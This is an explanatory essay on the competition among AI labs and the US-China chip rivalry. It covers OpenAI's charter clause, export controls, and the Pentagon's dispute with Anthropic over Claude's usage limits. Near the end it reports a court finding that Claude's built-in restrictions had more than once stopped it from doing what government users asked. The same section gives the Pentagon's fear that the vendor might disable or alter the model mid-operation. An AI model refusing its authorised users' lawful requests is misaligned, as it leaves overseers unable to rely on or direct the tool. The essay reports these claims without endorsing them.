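OpenAI's charter of April 2018 warned against a race and committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Brockman had explained the reasoning to Musk that January: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

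The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether another project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and how close it is to AGI. It also applies only if OpenAI is behind, so OpenAI never has to act while it believes it is ahead. And if three projects are close to AGI, helping one of them does not stop the third.

OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause. The closest it came was in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger. But the directors had just dismissed Altman and were looking for someone to run the company, and they did not say that Anthropic was closer to AGI. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. If OpenAI had believed this and thought Anthropic was careful, it would have had to consider the clause, though it could have argued that it was just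 as close to AGI.

OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the promise. An early draft of the 2019 announcement of the for-profit arm extended it to merging with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still mentioned the clause in 2023. But in 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but does not repeat the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter is still on OpenAI's website, and Altman, who promises in the same text to be open about changes of principle, doesn't say that this one has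 changed.

People often confuse this promise with a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. That clause did not concern helping a competitor, and it appeared to end in April 2026, according to Willison (2026).

### Anthropic's bet

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claim that they left in protest at OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or at its commercial products. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that it was more productive to pursue one's own vision than to argue with somebody else's.

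Anthropic set out its case for building frontier models in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. These models are expensive, so a safety-minded laboratory has to raise money and sell products. A company at the frontier can also influence what governments require and what competitors do. Amodei calls the influence on competitors a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid looking worse.

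Anthropic did not publicly name OpenAI as a rival it had to beat. But it argued, much as Altman had in 2015, that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those who build it. Both arguments have the same weakness, because another strong competitor may bring the technology sooner and leave everyone less time to make it safe.

Anthropic at first acted as if it took this objection seriously. It trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public already had was now smaller. A month later TechCrunch published extracts from Anthropic's pitch to investors. In it, the company predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far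 ahead for anyone to catch up, which gave investors a reason to put money in immediately.

### Two code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only small groups of outsiders try it. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December that Google had more reputation to lose from wrong answers than a start-up and was moving more cautiously. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red".

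In February 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. In April, partly because of OpenAI's success, the company merged Google Brain with DeepMind, which put Hassabis, the man OpenAI's founders had feared, in charge of nearly all of Google's AI research.

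The stakes named in these exchanges were commercial, whereas those named in 2015 had included preventing an AGI dictatorship. Google worried about its search business, and Microsoft wanted a share of it. OpenAI's leaders were also thinking about smaller competitors. In October 2022 Altman suggested to OpenAI's board that it release a free model before the start-up Stability did, partly because this would make it harder for new projects to raise money, according to an email reproduced by Willison.

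OpenAI's alarm came three years after Google's. *Sam Altman’s Internal Memo Sparks Panic Inside OpenAI* (Amin, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Altman told staff to expect difficult months because Google and Anthropic were closing the gap. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a code red, postponed work on advertising and other products, and moved people to improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days later. Its development must have started well before the memo, so the code red can at most explain when it was released.

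### How long do the leads last?

OpenAI's longest clear lead in this period began with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first competitor to overtake it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of unnamed models, a year later. After that, leads were shorter. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the gap between the site's two highest-rated models fell from 4.9 percent in 2023 to 0.7 percent in 2024. These ratings measure which answers people prefer, and two models with nearly equal scores may differ a good deal at long programming tasks.

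Release dates can also mislead, because companies don't always release models as soon as they are trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it to the public. A company's lead may therefore be longer than its public releases suggest, or a competitor that seems to be behind may be testing a better model.

In August 2026, Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman while Google was again struggling, this time to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that former Google employees, one of whom had co-founded another AI company, declared that Google had lost the contest, and that the head of a software company said Google needed to catch up in coding. Google did not attribute the leadership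 change to delayed models, and at the end of the year it was still one of the three leading developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Within four years, Google became alarmed, took the lead, and then was catching up again. This is evidence against the prediction in Anthropic's investor pitch, but it isn't conclusive, because the pitch was about the models that come after those of 2026.

### The case that this is the real race

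The companies compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, and they react to each other. Google reorganised its laboratories after ChatGPT, and OpenAI dropped other work after Gemini 3. Wallace's test for an arms race requires this kind of reaction between rivals, and the companies' own memos show it. Competing has also become far more expensive. Brockman testified that OpenAI now spends $50 billion a year on computing, more than 1,600 times as much as in 2017. A company that falls behind for long may lose the investors who pay for the next model.

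This evidence shows that the companies have competitors and are under pressure, but not that the race has a finish line. The lead has changed often, which suggests that so far they have been in a very expensive market competition. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly still take a lead of a few months very seriously.

### Did OpenAI create the race its founders feared?

In a comment under *OpenAI Email Archives*, a reader argues that DeepMind had no real competition for AGI in 2015, and that Musk's fear of Page led him to finance a competitor. Later events lend some support to this argument. OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Each founder could say that the existing laboratories were not to be trusted, and each added another competitor. Similarly, Dean and several colleagues left Google in August 2026 to start a company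 in which Google will invest.

The best evidence is Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT. Google had a chatbot but held it back, then hurried out Bard within months of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI clearly affected how soon the public got these products, and the money that followed paid for much larger models.

It is less clear that AGI research would otherwise have stayed slow. Google's researchers invented the transformer without prompting from OpenAI, and Facebook had a large laboratory with 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, by Sutskever's estimate. Someone would probably have trained large language models anyway, though perhaps some years later. Those years might have been valuable for safety research, but Google would not have been obliged to use them for it.

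Someone who accepts that OpenAI sped things up may still prefer the result to a monopoly. A single company could have taken the time to be careful, but outsiders could have done little to make it careful and would have had no second laboratory to compare it with. Competitors can check one another's claims and hire away staff who object to what their employer is doing, but they also give each other reasons to hurry. Brockman and Sutskever saw in 2017 that replacing Google with another company under one person's control would solve nothing. They did not ask whether several companies, none able to stop without losing ground to the rest, would be safer than one.

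## How did China become the named rival?

While OpenAI's founders worried about Google, officials in Washington began to worry about China. The Chinese government published an ambitious AI plan in 2017, and American politicians and executives have named China as the country to beat ever since, though they disagree about what that would involve. Under Joe Biden, beating China came to mean reaching AGI first and keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Officials under Donald Trump have more often taken it to mean getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips, even to China.

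### Two statements from 2017

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Its targets for the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage".

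In describing that competition, the State Council referred only to "the world's major developed countries", which it said were already issuing AI strategies. Barack Obama's White House, for example, had published one in October 2016. The State Council also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough experts. Much of the plan concerns industry, health care and an ageing population. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a Chinese AI boom already under way when the plan appeared, with advertisements on the Shanghai metro for AI English lessons.

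Six weeks later, at the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin told students that the leader in AI would rule the world. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), that remark brought AI to the forefront of international politics. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that Putin also made two less well-known comments. He called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its knowledge with the entire world if it led. Russia gave up little by promising this, because it had no AI company comparable to Google or China's Baidu. For the same reason, Americans who took the warning seriously had more cause to think of China than of Russia.

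US officials were already naming China as a rival in other fields. Trump's first National Security Strategy, published in December 2017, described China and Russia as challengers to American power. That same year, Altman told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in public money because China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, according to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

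### Zuckerberg and the Schmidt commission

Mark Zuckerberg warned about Chinese competitors at a Senate privacy hearing on 10 April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what laws might prevent another such case. Zuckerberg proposed special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but he also wanted American companies to be free to develop them. Later he called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" (Quartz, *Zuckerberg's talking points*). A photographer also captured his notes, which included a reply in case a senator raised breaking up Facebook, that this "strengthens Chinese companies" (Bloomberg Law, *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup*, 2018).

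He had a point about face recognition. China had three billion-dollar companies that worked only on the technology, and the United States had none. But Quartz attributes this largely to the backing of the Chinese government, which openly used face recognition to watch the public. A lighter privacy law in the United States would not have given American companies a similar government customer.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The other members included senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission told Congress that "we must win the AI competition" and that China's progress "should concern all Americans", as quoted by The Washington Times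 (2021). Work warned that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade, according to Defense One (2021). The commissioners wanted $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

The members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were more careful about the race metaphor than many who later cited them. The *Final Report* says in its executive summary that the race for AI supremacy is "not like the space race to the moon". The commissioners also thought that the United States could compete without ending joint research with China or all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. They recommended staying at least two generations ahead in chips.

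### "As large of a lead as possible"

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The old aim allowed a rival to progress as long as the United States did too, while the new one gave the government a reason to hold China back.

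Three weeks later, on 7 October, the administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, mentioned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. It later described the chips as "critical for military advantage". The bureau had already acted over human rights abuses in 2019, when it put several Chinese face-recognition firms on a trade blacklist for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

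AGI was not among the official reasons for the controls in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but some of the officials behind them had been thinking about AGI. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, more of Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025 that AGI would bring great economic, military and intelligence powers, so the United States had to lead. The case for the controls had therefore changed while the controls stayed in place, although the reasons given in 2022 do not depend on AGI being near.

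The 2022 controls also had a gap. They covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lowered the data-exchange speed of its chips and kept selling to China. The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with a package of rules that the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised at the time. Further rules followed in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described their aim as "delaying China's development of advanced AI", which is much broader than keeping chips out of weapons.

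In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. It also controlled the export of model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, for the first time. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the weight controls covered only closed models, so they did not apply to weights that were already free to download.

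### Three proposals from 2024

The fullest argument for reaching AGI before China is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were contributing a similar gain. Aschenbrenner extended both trends and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of it on AI research and might make a decade of progress in a year. On this reasoning, a country a few months ahead at the start of that year could end it with weapons a generation better than anyone else's. Aschenbrenner compared this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a lead of perhaps twenty or thirty years in military technology destroyed Iraq's army with very few losses of its own.

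He thought China could still win because it can build power stations quickly and because American labs guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. He therefore wanted much tighter security, data centres on American soil, and eventually a government project to build superintelligence. He also wanted a lead for the sake of safety, because a country two years ahead could spend some months making its systems safe, while one only two months ahead could not.

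Most of this argument depends on AI research speeding up as sharply as Aschenbrenner expected. If it doesn't, there is little reason to compare a lead of a few months to the US-led coalition's military advantage in the Gulf War. His advice on security is sound either way.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar for a group of countries in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His answer was an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to work at the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to strengthen its armed forces (the stick) and to offer a share in the economic and medical benefits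 (the carrot) to countries that supported the coalition and, in the end, to adversaries that stopped competing with it.

Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition used it to gain a lasting advantage. But he was asking the excluded countries to wait while their rivals armed, and then to accept terms. A government that expected those terms to include giving up power would have strong reasons to build its own chips or steal the technology. Amodei runs a company that would build some of the coalition's AI, which gives him an interest in the plan but doesn't make his argument wrong.

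In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, opened its recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, as the Army had done for the bomb. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for such a race, because Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had lost faith in its own bomb by the end of 1942.

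The three proposals name the same rival but differ widely on how to organise the effort. The commission wanted public money to go to private firms. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take charge, and Amodei wanted allies to take part.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Senator Chuck Schumer soon repeated the comparison. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January, because investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. That day Trump told Republican members of Congress that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries", though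 he added that cheaper AI would be a good thing.

The comparison with Sputnik suggested that the United States had to respond, but not how. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety, which he thought had "hamstrung American AI companies". Trump had revoked it on the day of R1's release, so R1 cannot have been the reason. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

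Amodei drew the opposite lesson about government controls. In an essay on DeepSeek that January, he argued that its costs were roughly in line with how fast AI was getting cheaper, and that it had trained on chips that the United States had not yet banned, had banned too late, or had failed to stop smugglers from shipping. He expected future models to need millions of chips, so tighter controls could still determine whether China had such models as soon as the United States did. Senator Josh Hawley went further than either and introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology and joint research with China, with prison sentences of up to twenty years.

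People thus used R1, a release from one Chinese company, to argue for fewer rules, for stricter rules on chips, and for cutting ties. The facts about R1 weren't enough to determine which was best. Whether R1 showed that the controls had failed depends partly on what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, which nobody outside the company could observe.

### What winning means under Trump

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan recommended removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies faster, and exporting a complete package of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries that could not buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. But it also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for ways of checking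 where exported chips end up.

Sacks gave the clearest definition of the new goal: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." A stack is all the products an AI service needs, from chips upwards. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, and moving their work to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, its Chinese competitor Huawei has fewer customers, and less money and feedback to improve with. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

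Sacks and Biden's advisers therefore agreed that China was the rival but disagreed about almost everything that followed from that. Part of the dispute is about when AGI will arrive. If it is two years away, every chip sold to China helps China at the worst moment, and Huawei's sales in 2035 hardly matter. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Someone who believes that has good reason to think about market share in ten years.

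Sacks's argument works only if selling chips to China weakens its drive to make its own. In the autumn of 2025, Chinese regulators were telling large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Beijing wanted to replace them whether or not Washington allowed the sales. China won't become dependent on American chips, as Lutnick hoped, unless it is willing to buy them. But Chinese companies did want Nvidia's chips, and if the government had to stop them from buying, China had not yet found a full substitute.

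### Chip rules in both directions

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes controls on China since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts". This uneven pace has been most noticeable since 2025.

| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
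| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip | Looser |
| May 2026 | Told exporters that Chinese-owned firms outside China need licences too | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Eased controls for the United Arab Emirates | Looser |
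| November 2026 | Restricted data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The January 2026 rule is the best example of the same words supporting the opposite policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) justifies the change by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", which was also why Biden's officials had restricted chips. The bureau would now judge applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their own chips, and could send China no more than half as many as they sold for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. Nvidia's newest and fastest chips remained off limits.

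These conditions combine the two meanings of winning. The limit on volume keeps China behind in computing power, while the sales keep its developers on American hardware. The bureau kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, so, oddly, a firm might get H200s in Shanghai that it could not get in Singapore. The guidance of 31 May 2026 then confirmed that Chinese-owned firms abroad needed licences, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight explained. The bureau let data centres that already had such chips keep using them for the time being (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

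Chinese companies could still get around the controls more simply by renting time over the internet on chips in a country such as Malaysia. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mostly with an exception for customers headquartered in the US. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be sent on from those countries.

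The rule's stated purpose, which resembles Biden's, is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to "train advanced SI models". SI stands for super intelligence, but the term is weak evidence of how soon the administration expects AGI, because the State Department had ordered its staff in October to use that wording in all official communications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also repeats Sacks's goal of "global adoption of American technology". The rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include withdrawing the January policy on the H200, so Chinese companies may still apply to buy the chip in China, even though they can no longer freely rent it abroad.

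Officials disagreed about chip sales up to the announcement. The Commerce Department's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, an unusual statement for the department to make about its own regulation. Earlier that month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report carried in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities had been investigating since 2024 on suspicion that Nvidia chips were reaching China through it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule appeared in the same week as Trump's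 trip to China to meet Xi Jinping, so a general hardening towards Beijing does not obviously explain it.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because America's best chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy", meaning China, and because it would protect the country's lead "in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

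### The case for naming China

People who name China as the rival worry first that its army may fight the American one, most likely over Taiwan. The 2017 plan supports their concern, because in it the State Council wants AI to "elevate national defense strength" and wants civilian and military research to benefit each other. An exporter can't reliably separate civilian from military uses, since the chips that train a shopping assistant can also train a system that picks targets or finds weaknesses in computer networks. This is the argument for controlling sales to the whole country and not only to its army. The argument is weaker for weapons such as small drones, which can run on chips far below the export limits, and stronger for work that needs large data centres.

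Authoritarian use of AI is a separate worry that does not depend on a war or on AGI. Schmidt's commission called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values individual liberty, in a passage quoted in *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021). The commissioners pointed to surveillance in China and its increasing spread abroad. The State Council's plan openly praises AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to maintain social stability, which is good evidence of what the government wanted from the technology. It is less clear that an American lead would prevent such use in China, since Chinese firms were already ahead in face recognition in 2018. A lead could do more in other countries, where governments choose between Chinese and American suppliers. There, selling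 widely, as Sacks wants, could also serve the commission's concern for liberty.

The value of a lead is the most disputed part of the case. For Sullivan and Amodei, it meant that democracies would have the strongest systems during a dangerous period. For Sacks, it means customers and standards. Aschenbrenner saw it as a safety margin, which is the only version in which the leader benefits from slowing down. It works only if the leader is willing to give up part of the lead, which he expected a government project to do. The companies that hold the American lead would have to slow down while competing with each other, and a chip rule aimed at China doesn't give them more time against their rivals in California.

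## When has the opponent been someone at home, or the technology itself?

Once China was the country to beat, American executives and politicians accused state regulators, safety campaigners and opponents of data centres of helping it. In early 2026 the Trump administration went further and treated an American AI company as a security threat in its own right. Over the same years, some researchers and executives came to argue that the main danger is AI that nobody can control, whichever country builds it.

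### Critics as China's helpers

Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay against safety regulation, quoted in Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". By that reasoning, any rule that slows American companies adds to the risk, and anyone who proposes such a rule unintentionally helps China.

Opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, used this argument in 2024. The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but the reason he gave was that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it is hard to say how much the warnings about China contributed.

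A year later the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but that supports having a single federal law as much as having none. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan and tied every proposal to China, including a request for looser copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

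In 2026 the accusations became more personal. Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Such propaganda may well exist, but many people who live near data centres complain that the centres raise their electricity bills, and that complaint could be true whether or not the propaganda exists.

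Transformer has a stake in this dispute, since its main funder also pays for work on AI risks, but the quotations are public and easy to check. The claim that a safety rule helps China could also be tested by estimating how many months the rule would delay American companies and what Chinese companies could do in that time, but a slogan on a website includes neither estimate.

### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

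Anthropic was an odd target for people worried about China. Amodei had long wanted tighter controls on chip exports, and US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

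Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible.

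On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

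Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth wrote that its aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, although government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed this. Both men presented Anthropic itself as the opponent, and neither mentioned China in these posts.

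### What the label is for

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, known as Section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that attackers could get into military computer systems through suppliers. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

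Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the use of Section 3252 against Anthropic unprecedented. The best-known ban on a technology supplier, the Chinese company Huawei, rests on a different law, in which Congress named the company. But Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about such decisions, so outsiders can't rule out an earlier secret case.

The second law, from 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The legal blog Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used and points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that.

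### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, explained the decision in a memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He later told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception.

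He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

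A stronger argument doesn't depend on either incident. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know that it will work, and in a democracy elected leaders decide which lawful operations to carry out. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". That is a good reason to buy from someone else. But the president's order also stopped the housing finance agency from using Claude, which this argument does much less to justify.

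### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not apply to an open disagreement over a contract.

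Lin did not believe the Pentagon feared sabotage. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

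On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, upholding the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The same three judges had refused to suspend it in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Under this broader law, the company's motives did not matter. Anthropic might be unable to reach a model already in use, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Stanciuc reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that Claude's built-in restrictions had already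 stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law, which also uses words such as "sabotage", was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on the language of the posts and on their timing, the day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential. Anthropic's history supports his finding, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without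 being punished, and the trouble began when it rejected the term.

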